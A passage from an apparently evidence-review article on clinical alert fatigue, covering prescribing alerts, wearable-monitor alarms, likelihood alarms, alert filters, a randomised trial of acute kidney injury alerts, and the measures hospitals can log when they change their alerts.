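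Clinicians prescribed a statin, which lowers cholesterol, within two days of 13% of the 11,588 visits with an alert recommending one. For alerts about drugs that lower blood pressure, the figure was 16% of 9,887 visits. Some of the decisions not to prescribe had causes other than distrust. Clinicians prescribed statins after 19% of visits mainly about diabetes but only 6% of other visits, although the alert was the same. They said that short appointments left little time for prevention when a patient had come about something else. They also worried about giving some of the drugs to women who might become pregnant, and about overwhelming patients with pills.

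Gold and colleagues could not tell how often clinicians read the alerts, and every clinic had a similar history with alerts, so they could not determine how much the old alerts mattered. A better test would introduce the same new alert at clinics where earlier alerts had been accurate and at clinics where they had not. Some clinicians did become less distrustful and rely on the new alerts more, either because alerts in general seemed more trustworthy or because they became convinced that the researchers had tested the new ones properly.

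### Alarms from wearable monitors

Wearable sensors let nurses monitor patients continuously on general wards, where staff usually check vital signs only every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff complained of interruptions, extra work and difficulty telling real deterioration from a faulty reading. In some studies, they ignored alarms or disengaged from the technology.

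The count of 30 out of 48 shows how common the problem is in published research, but not how severe it is on a typical ward. It gives a small pilot as much weight as a large trial. Shaw and colleagues set out to map the research, so they did not assess the quality of the studies. The studies also covered different devices and measured different things.

The review also reports that in some cases people deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because of earlier fatigue among nurses, but it does not specify whether nurses made that decision. *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* (Leenen, Rasing and colleagues, 2022), one of the studies it cites for this, tested monitoring without alarms, as its title indicates, so it is not evidence that nurses switched off alarms they had been given.

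Nurses may value continuous monitoring even if they dislike its alarms. *Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine studies, found that nurses felt more secure because monitoring detected deterioration earlier. But they also reported stress and too much data, and wanted fewer unnecessary alarms. An overall satisfaction score could hide the difference between their views of the monitoring and of the alarms.

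### How well people know their own behaviour

Only four of the 65 radiologists in the US survey said they looked less carefully when the tool found nothing. In Amsterdam and Zurich, seven of the 18 worried about relying too much on AI, but they usually described this as a future risk. The mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues gives reason to doubt these self-reports, since even readers who said they distrusted the software overlooked cancers it had left unmarked.

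A radiologist who ends her search a few seconds early may not realise it, or may not want to admit it, even in an anonymous survey. The low figure could also be accurate, since people who see many false flags may pay little attention to the tool when it flags nothing. A survey cannot settle this, so researchers would have to compare how well radiologists find the bleeds that the tool misses, with and without its output.

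The people who take part may also differ from those who do not, so neither the Boston study nor the European one can show how common an opinion is. In Boston, Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians through mailing lists, got four volunteers, and found the other 11 participants through colleagues' suggestions. They note that people with strong positive or negative views may have been more likely to take part, and that being interviewed by a senior doctor may have influenced what trainees said. Participation was much higher among the European radiologists, at 78%, but they all had experience with AI and were probably more interested in it than most.

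Some interviewees do not use the systems every day. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2025), in *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 17 experts in Germany, including developers, researchers and representatives of patients and health professions. The experts warned that staff would ignore alerts after too many false ones, and that staff under time pressure would adopt AI recommendations without question. Both are plausible, but interviews about what experts expect or fear cannot measure how often either happens.

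Memory may also distort what clinicians report. A false alert that interrupts an emergency is easier to remember than one a doctor dismissed in a second or a correct alert that confirmed a plan. Even an accurate report of trust may not predict what someone will do. Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians accepted advice they had rated poorly. To connect attitudes with actions, researchers could match each radiologist's survey answers with how often that radiologist changed a reading after a flag. The US survey was anonymous, which may have encouraged honesty but prevented this matching.

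Records can also be misleading, and users can sometimes explain why. Seven of the US radiologists commented that the tool's output sometimes came late or was unavailable when they needed it. If a flag arrives after a radiologist has finished her report, it might appear in the log as one she overrode, although she had no chance to consider it.

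## Trials of ways to reduce false alerts and restore response

When a hospital switches off some alerts, whether patients benefit depends on how staff respond to the rest and how many real problems then occur without an alert. Much of the research on prescribing alerts is too weak to settle this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, covers 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes. Few studies measure harm to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (2024), a review of primary and long-term care, lists five studies whose main outcome was harm, and only two that measured deaths.

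### Removing low-value drug alerts

Removing alerts saves less time than one might expect from clinicians' complaints. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month on its wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds per pop-up. Halving the number of pop-ups would save about 35 hours a month across the system. The larger benefit would have to come from clinicians paying more attention to the alerts that remain.

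Intensive care has many unnecessary alerts to remove. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians there override about 90% of drug-interaction warnings, and 84% of those overrides appear to be appropriate. Out of 100 warnings, clinicians rightly dismiss about 76 and wrongly dismiss about 14. Even if all 10 accepted warnings are valid, clinicians act on only 10 of 24 valid warnings.

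The same article describes a study of 9,887 patients at several hospitals in which intensive-care doctors received only the warnings that were highly relevant to their patients. Patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. When patients did receive such a combination, staff more often monitored them properly, and stays in intensive care became shorter.

The study is good evidence that narrowing alerts can improve care, because it counted the drugs patients received. Hiding alerts necessarily reduces overrides, but it cannot by itself reduce dangerous combinations, so the result also suggests that doctors responded better to the remaining warnings. The study does not rule out harm from the less dangerous combinations that no longer produced a warning, and many things besides drug alerts affect how long a patient stays in intensive care.

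### Letting only the gravest alerts interrupt

A hospital can keep minor alerts but display them without interrupting anyone. Some of the Boston clinicians suggested flags they could read without stopping work, or a batch of non-urgent alerts to clear when they had time.

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) examined a system that showed several types of drug check only when a doctor pressed a button. Most of the alerts were correct, but many were not relevant to the patient. Using a button stopped the interruptions. Doctors who pressed it still had to pick out the relevant alerts, and those who didn't press it got no warning. When AI Consult gave advice on request in Nairobi, clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

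Someone also has to decide which alerts are serious, and override rates are a poor guide. In the 2025 assessment, alerts about duplicate prescriptions were relevant most often, followed by information about kidney impairment. But other studies it cites found that clinicians were especially likely to override advice on adjusting doses for poor kidney function. If a hospital gave lower priority to the alerts its doctors usually override, it could downgrade some of its more useful warnings.

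The assessment measured how relevant the alerts were, not whether doctors prescribed more safely once the pop-ups stopped. To find that out, a hospital would have to compare serious prescribing errors under the two displays, including errors that triggered only an alert that did not pop up and that nobody opened.

### Alarms that state how likely a problem is

A conventional alarm is either on or off, so a borderline reading looks the same as an extreme one. A likelihood alarm adds a second threshold. Readings above the higher threshold trigger an alarm, and readings between the two trigger a warning that there may be a problem.

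Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested two alarm systems on 60 people running a simulated chemical plant. The participants ordered chemicals while an automated system checked a container every eight seconds. For half of them, the system had only a red alarm. For the other half, it flagged the same number of containers but showed most of them in amber, as possible faults. Per 100 containers, the second system gave 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were true. In each group, some participants could check containers themselves and others could not.

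| | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood system: alarm | Likelihood system: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, when checking was impossible | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked first, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants could not check, those with the likelihood system made fewer wrong decisions about containers. When they could check, users of both systems made about the same number of errors, but those with the likelihood system got more ordering done because they checked fewer alarms. They also trusted their system more. The cry-wolf effect persisted but shifted to the warnings, where a neglected alert was less likely to be a real fault.

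A later experiment suggests that a stricter alarm may work even better. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey gave each of 60 students one of four systems in a similar plant, and the students could not check the alerts. All four systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and 30% of containers were faulty.

| System | Share of alerts that were true |
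|---|---|
| Lenient alarm | 43% |
| Strict alarm | 69% |
| One warning level plus alarm | 29% (warning), 88% (alarm) |
| Two warning levels plus alarm | 18% (lower warning), 50% (higher warning), 88% (alarm) |

Students with the strict alarm missed significantly fewer faults than students with any of the other systems. Yet calculations from these figures show that the strict alarm did not sound for about 8 of every 30 faults, compared with about 1 for the lenient alarm. Students with the strict alarm made up the difference by responding every time it sounded, while most students with the lenient alarm responded to some alarms and ignored others. In the earlier made-up example, the stricter threshold likewise led to more treated patients.

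The system with two warning levels also did better overall than the lenient alarm, mainly because most of its users ignored the lower warnings, so it worked much like a strict alarm. The system with one warning level did not do significantly better than the lenient alarm. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe likewise found that a low threshold still hurt people's performance on their other tasks when they used likelihood alerts.

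These experiments counted misses and measured how participants responded, but like the earlier laboratory studies, they involved no patients, and faults were unrealistically common. When participants could check a container, the check was quick and always gave the right answer. The strict alarm's advantage might shrink or vanish on a ward where nurses can look at the patient, because they could check the lenient system's alerts instead of guessing.

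### Delays and personal limits on bedside monitors

Monitors often sound for a reading that returns to normal within seconds. With a short delay, they sound only if the problem lasts. In the Kenyan newborn unit described earlier, a 30-second delay would have removed 87% of the alarms.

The delay would also have made every remaining alarm 30 seconds late. On the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses typically took about ten minutes to answer a potentially critical alarm, so an extra half minute would have made little difference. In the same hospital's intensive care unit, the typical response took 1.6 minutes in the quietest periods, and the delay would have added almost a third to that. Any delay is too long when a heart has stopped, so a sensible rule would make the delay depend on how dangerous the reading is, with no delay for the most dangerous readings.

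Personal limits can prevent alarms that are correct but require no action, which made up most of the alarms about a child's condition in that intensive care unit. A child with a heart defect may always have an oxygen level below the ward's standard limit, and lowering the limit for that child would stop the alarms. But staff might forget to reset the limit when the child's condition changes, or the child might deteriorate without crossing it. One of the Boston clinicians similarly wanted sepsis pop-ups to stop appearing once a doctor had noted that a patient's blood pressure was always low.

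Engineers can easily count the alarms that a delay or a wider limit would remove by replaying stored readings under the new settings. They can use the same readings to count the patients who later needed emergency treatment but would have had a late alarm or none. Only a trial can test whether nurses would answer the remaining alarms faster, and the result is hard to predict. In the larger study by Bonafide's group, nurses who had heard many non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours were no slower than others. New settings might therefore reduce alarms without changing how soon nurses reach a child in danger.

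### Sending alerts to a pharmacist or nurse

Alerts can go to pharmacists as well as doctors. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions* (2024) studied a hospital that used pop-ups to discourage prescribing certain antimicrobial drugs together with products containing metals, which can interfere with the drugs' absorption. The pop-ups appeared to both the doctors ordering the drugs and the pharmacists dispensing them. Doctors ordered the combination less often, and pharmacists queried more of the remaining orders, but many still got through. The study covered only one hospital and measured prescriptions, so any effect on patients' infections is unknown.

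Here, as in the MetroHealth sepsis trial described earlier, the pharmacists were a second check, and doctors still received every alert. A filter would instead send alerts to one person first and pass on only those that person considered valid.

The Johns Hopkins records suggest what such a filter might do. Clinicians there confirmed 71% of the true sepsis alerts they evaluated and about 25% of the false ones. Suppose a nurse did equally well with the 135 alerts in the report's first sepsis example, of which 40 were true. She would pass 28 true alerts and 24 false ones to the doctor. The doctor would receive 52 alerts instead of 135, and the share that were true would rise from 30% to 54%. But the doctor would get no alert for 12 patients with sepsis. A few hours later, the hospital could recheck the patients whose alerts she rejected, since some may have developed clearer symptoms.

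The nurse would still have to deal with all 135 alerts. If she became fatigued, the doctor would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the system was improving. A trial therefore needs to review the alerts the nurse stopped and should count her time as well as the doctor's.

### Filters trained on past responses

Software can also filter alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020) presents a validated model for alerts about drugs and diseases. The model is meant to predict which alerts doctors would override, so that those alerts can be hidden. Validation on past records can show how well a model predicts what doctors did, but not whether the doctors were right.

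Doctors often responded wrongly to appropriate alerts in the emergency department study described earlier, where only 28 of 382 alerts were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reports that about 6% of all alerts, or roughly 23, received an inappropriate response, and that nearly two-thirds of these were appropriate alerts. Doctors therefore mishandled roughly 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, but only about 8 of the other 354. The study suggests that so many useless alerts had made overriding a habit. A model trained on these doctors' responses would learn to treat about half of the appropriate alerts as unwanted.

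The next example uses invented figures for 1,000 alerts at a hospital with tired staff.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Warrant action | Acted on | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 600 | 6 | 12 | 98% |
| Drug interaction | 300 | 90 | 15 | 95% |
| Overdose | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50% |

A filter that hides every type of alert with an override rate above 90% removes 900 alerts and lowers the hospital's override rate from 92% to 50%, but it also hides 96 of the 156 valid alerts. If reviewers instead judged which alerts warranted action, the hospital would hide only the allergy alerts and lose 6 valid ones. Its override rate would still be 84% at first, so the safer filter would look less successful.

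Staff ignored nearly all of the interaction alerts, but they might have started to notice them once the 600 allergy alerts were gone. Hiding the interaction alerts as well prevents this, and it leaves the model with no new responses that could correct it. A hospital can reduce this risk by continuing to show a random sample of the alerts the filter would hide and asking reviewers to judge them.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions, and that a model trained at one organisation may not work at another. It proposes instead hiding allergy alerts when there is evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely. A Boston doctor complained of such alerts for patients recorded as allergic to paracetamol who had taken it six times during their last stay. This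 method avoids relying on what tired doctors clicked, but it needs complete records, because a patient whose reaction appears only in a doctor's notes could look as though she had tolerated the drug. An order for an antihistamine soon after the dose may be another sign of a reaction.

Software can also learn from prescriptions instead of from overrides. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), a systematic review, describes a system studied by Segal and colleagues that flags prescriptions unlike the usual pattern. It produced few alerts, few of them were false, and doctors changed later orders in response. This approach avoids learning from overrides caused by fatigue, but a mistake that many doctors make would look normal to it. The changed orders also don't show how many errors the system missed.

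### A kidney alert that was nearly always right

A large trial of alerts for acute kidney injury gives reason to doubt the assumption behind all these remedies, that clinicians and patients would be better off if more alerts were valid. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms of its own, and doctors often overlook it. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood.

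In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States to usual care with or without a pop-up alert. The pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. Once that clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis of acute kidney injury, they stopped seeing the pop-up for 48 hours, but colleagues who opened the record still saw it. The pop-up offered to add the diagnosis to the patient's list of problems and linked to a set of tests. For patients in the other group, the software recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians.

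Laboratory errors wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having the condition, so false alerts were not the problem. Clinicians acted only slightly more often with alerts than without them. The table gives the main results.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on the list of problems | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
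| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alert did not improve the main outcome, which combined worsening injury, dialysis and death. The confidence interval ran from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase, so it excluded the 20% reduction that the researchers had thought would justify an interruptive alert.

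The deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals are harder to interpret. There, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.5%). Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The small difference in the other direction at the teaching hospitals could easily be chance. But at the non-teaching hospitals, adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and test results reduced the excess without removing it. The death rate there two years before the trial was 8.6%, so the rate among patients with alerts was unusually high.

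The researchers looked for a cause and did not find one. Extra fluids, drug exposure, specialist consultations and the type of clinician who received the alert did not explain the deaths. The number of other alerts did not explain them either, which counts against alert fatigue as the cause. The researchers suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to act when nothing was needed. Larger teaching hospitals might also have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis, but conclude that their assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, was wrong.

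The earlier alert for acute kidney injury named a condition that has many causes and no proven general treatment, and it did not identify anything in the patient's care that should change. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a more specific version that flagged drugs that could worsen the injury. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs in the trial, which had over 5,000 patients, and that one subgroup had better outcomes. The subgroup benefit needs confirmation, but the change in prescribing shows that clinicians will act on an alert that gives them something definite to do.

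Other research on kidney alerts is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, more dialysis, and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but not with fewer deaths. The type of study appears to matter. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, whereas randomised trials found less benefit and sometimes possible harm. In its own randomised trial, an alert changed care without improving outcomes.

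### What to log before and after a change

A hospital that changes its alerts should start logging well before the change. Four measures would show whether the change has improved the response to alerts or only reduced their number.

- **Alerts per clinician per shift.** An average for the whole hospital can hide one nurse who receives most of them. Repeats should count, because each one interrupts.
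- **Positive predictive value.** Reviewers who don't know how the clinician responded can estimate this from a random sample of alerts.
- **Appropriate response rate.** This is the share of alerts warranting action that staff acted on, compared with the rate before the change.
- **Cases found with no alert.** These come from later diagnoses, emergencies and a random sample of patients whom the system never flagged.

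In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 110 cases a month that call for action, and it tries two ways of cutting its alerts by 60%.

| | Before | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Alerts per clinician per shift | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Alerts warranting action | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Of these, acted on | 40 (40%) | 72 (80%) | 24 (40%) |
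| Cases with no alert | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Both changes reduce the burden on staff and raise the share of alerts that are true. Staff act on 72 valid alerts after the first change, up from 40, which more than makes up for the ten extra cases the system misses. They act on only 24 after the second, and the system misses 40 more cases. A hospital that recorded only the measures in the first four rows could consider both changes a success.

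A silent trial can supply some of these figures for a new alert. Khan and Schnipper's hospital usually collects data silently for a few weeks, and sometimes a month, before an alert goes live. This shows how often the alert would appear and how often it would be right, but not how staff will respond, so the baseline for response has to come from the first weeks of live use. Ray and colleagues look for a sustained fall from the baseline, so the hospital has to keep measuring. One member of the Boston information systems team admitted that reviews after six months had slipped.

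The hospital could introduce the change on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. This would help separate the effect of the change from that of new staff or treatments. It should also record deaths, emergency transfers and drug injuries on all the wards. A single hospital will rarely have enough of these events to detect a modest effect, so several would need to make the same change and pool their results.
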